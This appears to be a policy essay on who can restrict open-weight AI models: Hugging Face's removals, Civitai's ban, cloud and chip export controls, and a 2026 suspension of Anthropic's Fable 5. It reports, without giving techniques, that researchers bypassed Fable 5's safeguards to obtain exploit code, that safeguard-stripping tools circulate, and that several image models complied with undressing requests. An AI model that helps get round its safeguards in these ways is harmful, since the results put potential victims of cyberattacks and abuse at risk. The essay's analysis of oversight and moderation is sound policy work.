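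### What a platform can do to a model

Hugging Face's policy lists steps ranging from asking an uploader for changes to closing the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*.

| Measure | New downloads from the site | People who already have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning label | Continue once the visitor clicks past the warning | Notice nothing |
| Drop the model from rankings and feeds | Probably fall, because fewer people come across it | Notice nothing |
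| Require sign-in or acceptance of terms | Continue for anyone the model's owner admits | Keep it, but need permission to download it again |
| Remove the model | Stop from that page | Keep it, but can't get updates there |
| Ban the uploader | Stop from all of the uploader's pages | Keep it, but must look elsewhere for the uploader's later work |

The model's owner controls the sign-in requirement. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, owners can approve access requests automatically or one at a time. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff wrote that they might *request* the requirement for a high-risk model. Owner control suits a laboratory that wants to know who is using its work, but it is useless against someone who uploaded a model to help attackers, because that person would decide whom to admit.

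Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove every copy on the company's own servers. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), copies that other users have made stay up when an account is closed, so staff have to find and remove them separately. Removal can also disrupt harmless users, because some software fetches a model from the site automatically and could fail if the page disappeared. A criminal who had already saved the file could still use it.

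### How much passes through one site

A removal matters more if people rarely look elsewhere. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. A group of 2,875 models, about one in 300 of those studied, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. These models were chosen because each had been among the 200 most popular in at least one week.

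The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The index would be 1 if a single developer had all the downloads and 0.1 if ten developers had equal shares. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell, but began to rise again in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the two largest accounts were lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 9.6%. Together they add only about 0.036 to the index.

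By that measure, no developer dominates open models. But all these developers were using the same site, whose staff could remove any of their models. If Hugging Face had 80% of the world's downloads of open models, it would add 0.64 to an index of hosting platforms by itself. (The 80% is invented. A study of one site can't show how much traffic goes to the others.)

Download counts are also a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day, and some of those come from automated software that never runs the model. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it.

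Popular intermediaries such as lmstudio-community make removal harder because they repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. The study found that this layer of intermediaries is growing. If Hugging Face removed an original model, its staff would also have to track down the repackaged versions.

### Content and tools

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain why moderators can't judge a model just by looking at it, as they usually can with a social network post. A model can contain objectionable material and can also be a tool for producing it.

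A model memorizes some of its training data, so its file may hold private or illegal text that nobody can see by opening it. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an early open model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Moderators could learn more by examining the training data, but developers are disclosing less of it. Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

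Gorwa and Veale describe three possible grounds for action on models as tools: what the developer intended, what people have done with the model, and what they could do with it.

Intention is the easiest to check because moderators can read the model's title and description, but an uploader can write a more innocent description. Evidence of actual misuse is more convincing, but it arrives after the harm, and moderators have to find it outside their own site. A rule about potential use would allow earlier action, but it would require moderators to test models and could cover almost any capable model. Since people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, such a rule might require Hugging Face to remove the original as well as the altered versions.

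Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first well-known case, in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had trained GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for hate speech. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run a bot that posted on the forum more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

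Three days later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was at first willing to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. That would have stopped casual visitors from using it while leaving it available to researchers, such as those who build hate speech detectors. Staff then decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which is true, but Kilcher had already shown what this tool did when someone ran it on a forum.

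The company published a content policy that August and widened it in June 2023. The new version banned, among other things, material that breaks "an applicable License". Gorwa and Veale point out that model licenses increasingly contain conditions about behavior, so under this clause, breaking a developer's private terms can be grounds for removal.

Hugging Face removed models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took one down himself, saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the license terms of the underlying software and that Hugging Face's own rules banned impersonation without consent. Hugging Face left up singing models of President Joe Biden, to which both reasons would apply equally.

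Nobody has shown that Hugging Face removed the Xi models to please Beijing, but readers could easily suspect it because the removals came to light weeks after the company confirmed that China had blocked its site. Somebody may have reported the Xi models while nobody reported the Biden ones, and a site that relies on reports will treat similar files differently. But the suspicion is hard to dispel when a company doesn't check for similar files after a removal.

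In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Yet Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 model with its safeguards removed to visitors who accepted some conditions. Other uploaders still advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one such model said they had tested its ability to write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

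Thousands of models with safeguards removed are harder to classify, because their uploaders don't mention attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face itself used GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in because commercial models refused to analyze the logs. Leaving these models up may therefore be defensible, but that doesn't explain why models advertised for attacks remain.

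### Tools that run on Hugging Face's machines

Hugging Face has much more control over its "Spaces", small applications that let people use a model in their browsers. Many run on the company's computers, so if staff switch one off, everyone loses access at once, as with any hosted model.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined these applications for AI Forensics, a research group that investigates technology companies. On June 25, 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check their output, and none checked users' requests.

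The researchers then asked the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine complied with a plain request.

To see what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of which were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

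It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people had sent the requests. A few persistent users could have raised the percentage by rewording their requests and trying again after an error message. The experiment still shows that people send sexual requests to ordinary-looking tools, and the test of the nine models shows that many of the tools would probably have fulfilled them.

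Two days after the study came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue and asked whether Hugging Face had tried to filter requests or scan results across its whole platform. Her letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards but considered such platform-wide filtering or scanning technically impossible.

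AI Forensics replied with a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce such images, and its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) presents the prototype as evidence that automatic detection is feasible. The prototype solves an easier problem than the one Hugging Face described, because it tests each application instead of inspecting every picture that users make. Testing applications may also be more useful, since staff could then require safeguards or switch the Space off. They would still need to check the results, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless Spaces would produce almost 15,000 false alarms if nearly all of the site's 1.5 million Spaces were harmless.

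### The Civitai ban

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models designed to reproduce the appearance of real people, while Hugging Face did not. This difference provides something close to a natural experiment in removal.

Many people already had copies of models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had found almost 35,000 of these models available to download, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of more than 400 times each.

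Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under pressure from payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. But it had announced the ban beforehand and given uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Users organized to save them and reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

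The new pages had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. 404 Media identified the models with the help of two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had a list of the deleted files and their digital fingerprints. Hugging Face could in principle use such a list to block exact copies, whatever their titles. A slightly altered file would have a different fingerprint and get through.

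Roughly a tenth of the deleted models had thus reappeared on one other site, but that share does not show how much the ban reduced use of the models. People probably saved the most popular ones first, so that tenth may have accounted for most of the earlier use. Others may have reappeared on sites that nobody checked. On the other hand, a model with a meaningless title is harder to find than one with an actress's name on it, and many former users may have given up. To measure the reduction, researchers would need to know how many people used these models before and after the ban, and nobody has published those figures.

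Advance notice of a new freeze power protects a blockchain's users, but Civitai's advance notice of a ban gave people time to copy the files that the ban was meant to remove. A platform that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading therefore has a reason to act first and explain afterward, though it can still publish its general rules well in advance.

Civitai's payment processors were a control point that a visitor asking who ran the site would have missed. They couldn't delete a model, but they could threaten the site's income. Many people will approve of how they used that power, but the ban covered every model of a real person, including two of Russian President Vladimir Putin that could have served for political satire. Users had no vote on the payment companies' standards and no obvious way to appeal.

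### What friction achieves

An incomplete removal can still prevent harm by increasing the time, effort or skill needed to get a model. How much it helps depends on whether the harm comes mostly from many casual users or from a few determined ones.

Suppose 1,000 people would each use an image model to make one abusive picture of a different person, and removing the model from a hosting platform leads 900 of them to give up. The removal spares 900 victims, though the other 100 are no better off.

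Now suppose 20 capable criminal groups want a model that can write exploits, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If removal discourages two groups, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. (The numbers in both examples are invented, and the second assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently.) Removal would have to stop nearly all the groups to make a large difference, and capable groups are the most likely to have another source or to remove a model's safeguards themselves. People can also share model files over peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator who could take the files down.

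Friction is therefore a better defense against deepfakes than against expert hackers. It may still keep dangerous tools away from less skilled attackers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the altered models to everyone.

### A disclosed power with unclear rules

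Hugging Face passes the first part of the test for hidden control points, because anyone who uploads a model can learn who has the power to remove it. Its staff can take down a page without anyone else's consent. In its terms, the company reserves the right to remove content "at our sole discretion" and to close accounts with or without a reason or warning.

But these terms are too broad for an uploader to predict what Hugging Face will do. The more detailed content policy helps somewhat, but according to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to restrict other kinds of content as machine learning develops. The cases also suggest that enforcement is inconsistent. Besides the Xi models and the altered versions of GLM-5.3, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models whose file names openly advertised pornographic images of female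 celebrities. The policy plainly forbids such models, but Hugging Face had not enforced it against them.

The staff of a platform hosting 3 million models are bound to overlook some violations. They could still publish the reason for each removal and look for close equivalents when they take down a prominent model. GitHub, a site for sharing software, has a more specific rule for judging AI tools. It considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation and links contain, and what support its maintainers offer, which makes it harder to escape a ban by changing a project's title.

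Hugging Face has some safeguards against misuse of its power. Reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so other users can see the complaint and answer it. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. But the policy sets no deadline for a decision, so a developer whose business depends on the site could lose customers while waiting.

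An uploader can also leave the platform, which is easier than leaving a blockchain because the model works just as well when downloaded from another site. The uploader mainly loses visibility. This limits the harm an unfair removal can do to an established developer with its own website, but a student with an unknown model may depend on Hugging Face for nearly all of the model's audience.

### What changes when Nvidia owns the platform

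Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would change who ultimately controls the site's power over models, without adding to that power. When Hugging Face raised money in 2023, its investors included Nvidia, the rival chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and Google and Amazon. After the purchase, Nvidia would own the whole site.

Nvidia sells the chips that many of these models run on, so it benefits when people use them more. It therefore has a commercial reason to keep the site open to all developers, and perhaps to be slow to remove popular models. Nvidia also publishes its own models, so it would set the rules for a site where they compete with other developers' models. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling the company the site's largest contributor of open models and data,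 with more than 500 models.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support models "from every model builder" and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. The first promise matters especially to Chinese developers, whose models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to August 2026, by Delangue's figures. But that promise doesn't specify which models are too dangerous to distribute, and a commitment made in an announcement is easier to withdraw than a rule that an outside body can enforce.

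Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies a subtler risk, that Nvidia could steer developers toward its own products. It could do this without removing any models. Users would find the page missing if Hugging Face deleted a competitor's model, and they could complain. But if Hugging Face moved the model from third place to thirtieth in the rankings, they might just think it had become less popular.

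## Computing power as a control point

Nvidia had some influence over open models before it agreed to buy Hugging Face, because it makes the processors that many of them run on. A model file is useless without a machine that can run it, and the largest models need expensive machines. The companies that make or rent out these machines may therefore be able to stop some uses of a model even when its developer can no longer recall it.

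### How much memory a model needs

A language model writes its answer one short piece of text, or token, at a time. For each token the processor has to read the model's weights, so it works quickly only if they are in its own fast memory. The space they need is easy to calculate:

**Memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Users can round these numbers to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter and usually makes the answers only a little worse.

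| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | At least seven 80 GB processors |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least eighteen 80 GB processors |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3. AKE's risk briefing *China* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the largest open-weight system yet. The processor counts are minimums. Seven processors have 560 GB of memory in total, which leaves 60 GB for the intermediate results that build up as a conversation gets longer.

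Someone without enough fast memory can still run a large model slowly. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the owner could keep the weights on a disk and read each part when it is needed. Suppose a model uses 16 GB of weights per token and the disk reads 5 GB a second. Each token then takes 3.2 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes 53 minutes. A million-token search for software flaws would take 37 days. A shortage of memory therefore rules out most serious work with the largest models, but not all of it.

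Large models therefore need data centers or costly hardware, while small ones run on a gaming graphics card. This difference offers protection only while dangerous abilities are confined to large models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, which makes AI cheaper and available on more kinds of device. If a 35-billion-parameter model could one day write exploits as well as GLM-5.3, attackers would not need a data center to produce them.

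### Who could refuse service

Three kinds of company stand between a large model and most of the people who might want to run it.

| Company | What it can see | How fast it could act | Lawful users it might cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that rents out processors | Who pays, how many processors they use and how busy these are, but usually not what they compute | Minutes, once it has decided | Everyone who relies on the suspended customer's service |
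| Firm that hosts open models for paying users | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to look | Seconds for one account | Security testers whose requests resemble an attacker's, or every customer if it drops the model |
| Chip maker | Who bought the chips, and perhaps why | Weeks or months, because it can stop only future deliveries | Other buyers in the same country or from the same dealer |

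The hosting firm is best placed to see how a model is used. If a customer asks for ransomware, the firm can read the request, refuse it and close the account, much as OpenAI can with its own hosted models. But the firm doesn't own the model, and a customer it turns away can use the same model through another host or rent processors and run it privately.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows much less. A group running GLM-5.3 to attack banks and a bank running it to check its own software would have similar bills. The company could inspect the machines, but its customers pay partly for a promise not to, and some encrypt their work to prevent it. The company will therefore mostly act on tips from victims or the police. It could suspend an account within minutes of a tip, but the tip may come weeks after the attack.

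Renting processors also weakens Tse and colleagues' argument that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest open models. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, a group could run a trillion-parameter model on eight rented processors for a 48-hour weekend for about $1,150. The group would still need people who know how to use the model, and they may be harder to find than the money.

Chip makers are the slowest of the three, because an ordinary chip keeps working even if its maker objects to the owner. Governments have also been reluctant to interfere with installed chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published guidance on which exports of advanced chips need a license. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop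 using or servicing chips they already had. BIS did not define "bona fide".

### What export controls can reach

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or people. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer and writer Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Khawam begins with a contrasting case, in which a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for every customer worldwide. An order to Z.ai could not switch off the copies of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 that others have already downloaded.

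A license requirement works when users depend on a supplier who can be ordered not to supply them. Once a model's weights are published, so many people can soon pass on copies that it hardly matters whether any one of them obeys. The useful control points are therefore things that a user still has to get from someone else, such as chips, rented processors or a hosted service.

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The control did not cover weights that a developer had already published, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to an attempt to "restrict access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online". It adds that adapting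 a published model to a special purpose, including a military one, can cost as little as $200.

Closing the exemption would have achieved little. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports Are Not the Solution* predicts that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and could set back innovation. It recommends judging each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release, so that the decision is made while the developer still has full control. Other countries' rules would not fill the gap either, since SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* finds that whether and how far international export control standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

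### The rule of November 19, 2026

The United States has had more success with chips, though for several years its controls had an obvious gap. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access "a path of least resistance". It was hard to stop legally because the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

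The new rule attaches the condition to the chips instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

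"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common processor, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centers count together if they are networked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the rule simply by splitting networked chips between two buildings. An operator with truly separate sites might be able to keep each one below the threshold.

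Data centers that were already providing this much power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much more to an operator that wants to buy next year's chips than to one that is content with the chips it has.

The same rule formally abolished the 2025 control on model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. For now, US export policy has shifted from controlling model weights towards controlling computing hardware. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published two weeks after the rule took effect, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

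### Slowing the next model or stopping the last one

A limit on computing power can delay the development of a new model or make an existing one harder to misuse. The November rule is much better suited to delaying new models.

Training a large model takes thousands of processors working together for months, and a company can't easily divide that work among scattered sites with slow connections. A limit on linked data centers therefore targets the main vulnerability of large-scale training, but it does not stop all training. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which 760 H100s could supply in about 115 days if they ran without interruption. A Chinese company could still train a model of that kind under the threshold, but a model that required twenty times as much computing would take more than six years.

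The same 760 processors could hold more than a hundred copies of a finished trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a criminal group might need to run only one. The threshold would have to be about a hundred times lower to affect that group, and it would then also cover a great many university laboratories and small firms.

The rule also sorts customers by nationality rather than by what they do. A data center needs a license to let a Chinese company train a translation model, but the rule does not cover a ransomware gang with a shell company in Europe. The rule has another purpose, so this is not really a fault. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on physical shipments, and does not mention misuse of open models.

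Chatham House finds that past controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies but did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open-weight models. We can't tell from this how much better or earlier those models would have been without the controls. Even a few months' delay would give people time to fix software, but the controls also delay harmless models from the same companies.

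### Checking who the customer is

Cloud companies need to know who their customers are to refuse dangerous ones. "Know your customer" rules already require banks to check the identity of anyone who opens an account. Several proposals would require similar checks on people who rent processors.

BIS has tried a version of this in China. A January 2026 rule allows some exports of advanced chips there if the importer vets its own customers and keeps barred ones from using the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule's weakness is that it relies on the importer to turn away paying customers on behalf of a foreign government. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the new licensing terms for one such chip, Nvidia's H200, difficult to audit and enforce. In early 2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act,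 which would bring some foreign rentals of American computing power under export control. The institute expects the bill to require more identity checks.

Identifying customers would help most after an attack. Investigators who trace the attack to a rented machine could learn who paid for the machine, and a banned customer could not return under another email address. Identity checks would do less to prevent a first offense, since a criminal with no record would pass. Criminals could also use stolen identities and shell companies, which get past banks' checks.

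The drawback for lawful users is that someone keeps a record of who rented what. A journalist who runs an open model on rented processors to search leaked documents has good reason to want her name kept off that list, which a government could ask for or thieves could steal. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raises the more practical objection that limits on remote access would disrupt legitimate users such as universities, which often have students and partners from many countries on a single account.

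A size threshold would spare most of these people, but it brings back the problem of the hundred copies. If only customers who rent 500 processors have to identify themselves, both the journalist and the ransomware gang can stay anonymous. If the threshold is eight, the gang has to show a passport or forge one, but nearly everyone else who wants to run a large open model in the cloud has to prove their identity too. An identity check at 500 processors is therefore a reasonable way to watch for secret training, but a poor way to catch misuse. Firms that host open models could do more about misuse by looking for suspicious requests, though that means reading what their customers write.

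### Controls built into chips

Another proposal is to build the control into the processor, so that its maker or a government keeps some power over it after the sale. The designs differ considerably in how much power they provide.

The mildest is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away by cable. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur is not in China. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look closer. The check would help catch smugglers, but it would not show who was renting the chip, which was the problem that led to the November rule.

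A stronger design would make the chip stop working unless it received a signed permit about once a month. Whoever issued the permits could then shut down a data center by not renewing them. This would give the issuer control over any copy of a model running on those chips. That control would apply to harmful and beneficial uses alike, because the multiplications that produce an exploit look like the ones that produce a vaccine design.

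The security objection to permits is serious. On a blockchain, a stolen key that can only pause withdrawals does limited damage, but someone who stole the permit key for chips, or knocked out the servers that issue permits, could stop the computers of hospitals and power companies along with everyone else's. The chips would stop when their permits expired, unlike Balancer's pools, which kept running after the power to pause them expired. Designers could let chips slow down instead of stopping, or spread the signing key among several organizations, but attackers would still have a strong reason to look for a flaw.

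The power would also be easy to abuse. A government in a trade dispute could threaten to let another country's permits lapse. Foreign buyers would know this before they ordered, and some would choose chips from a country they trusted more or one that promised no such controls. The scheme would then mainly cover the customers its designers worried about least. Even a location check would tell an outsider where a company keeps its machines. Chips already sold without the feature would also keep working for years.

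This makes a remote off switch hard to justify for misuse that a hosting firm could stop by closing one account. It doesn't rule out a location check whose purpose and limits buyers can read about in advance.

### How cloud companies differ from validators

Cloud companies and validators can both refuse to process something without anyone's key or password. But on many chains, validators with a little over a third of the voting weight can make their refusal binding on all the others.

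A cloud company can turn a customer away but can't stop other companies from accepting them, just as a validator that only leaves a transaction out of its own blocks can't stop other validators from including it. Suppose 30 companies rent out suitable processors, and each independently turns a dangerous customer away 95% of the time. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The customer can also copy a 500 GB model to a new provider in about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, whereas a thief whose coins are frozen on Sui can't move them to another chain.

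The companies could set up their own procedure, for example a shared list of banned customers. They would need to agree on what evidence puts someone on the list and how a person gets off it, and they would face the same complaint as Sui's validators, that a list meant for thieves can also be used against dissidents. Competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone may also break competition law. Without a shared list, each company decides alone, usually without telling the others, so a banned customer can go to another company whether or not the ban was justified.

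Governments wrote the common lists that do exist. Under the January 2026 rule, Chinese importers have to check remote users against US lists of barred parties, and thousands of exporters already check their buyers against the same lists. Many companies therefore refuse the same customer without having to agree among themselves. But one government decides whom they refuse, and a provider that needs no American chips can ignore the decision.

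## Who may hold emergency power over open models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. With such an order, a government can do much more than give cloud companies a list of people to refuse, at least when a model runs on one company's servers. An open model doesn't depend on one company's servers, but its developer, a hosting platform, a cloud company, a government or an international body might still claim an emergency power over it.

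### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

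In a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality that evening, so it suspended access for everyone.

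Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export license for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the two legal provisions he relied on, one for interim controls on emerging technologies and one for goods that might reach military intelligence agencies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of the second provision odd, because it concerns specific countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from every country and cut off people in Canada too. The essay also questions whether answering a prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code.

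The two sides disagreed on most of the important points, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

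Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and a copy of Kimi could check it. If the result is right, the order took this ability away from one company's customers but not from people who had downloaded a rival's model.

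Nobody outside the executive branch knew what would end the suspension. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask who could restore access and by what criteria. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. Congress, 2026), they also asked whether open-weight models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

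The suspension ended through negotiation. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved US organizations, and on June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, according to Noqta. Fortune (2026) suggested that this risk could create uncertainty for Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

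If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the same letter could have made it take down the download page three days later, but every copy would have kept working. Anyone with a copy could have removed the safeguards, so they wouldn't have needed Amazon's trick. Anthropic could not have settled the dispute with a better filter. But its customers would not have lost 18 days to what may have been a mistake.

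Export law also gets weaker once weights are released. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, because weights are the technology itself. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the same regulations exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. A government that wants to use export law against a model's weights therefore has to act before the developer publishes them.

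### The American framework exempts open models

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for new models, but Lutnick used a different law.

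The White House showed the resulting framework to selected companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes the exemption as applying to American open-weight models, and reports that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities increased sharply. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies the same day that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

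The exemption helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they face fewer obstacles. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the exemption also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that any reason for checking closed models applies to open ones too. Officials could test what an open model does without its safeguards, much as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The usual objection, that people can strip out the safeguards in minutes, is a good reason not to test the safeguards themselves, but it doesn't rule out this test. The 30 days before release are also the developer's last chance to decide against releasing an open model. The White House exempted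 open models from the early review, and so gave up the one check that would work better on them than on closed models.

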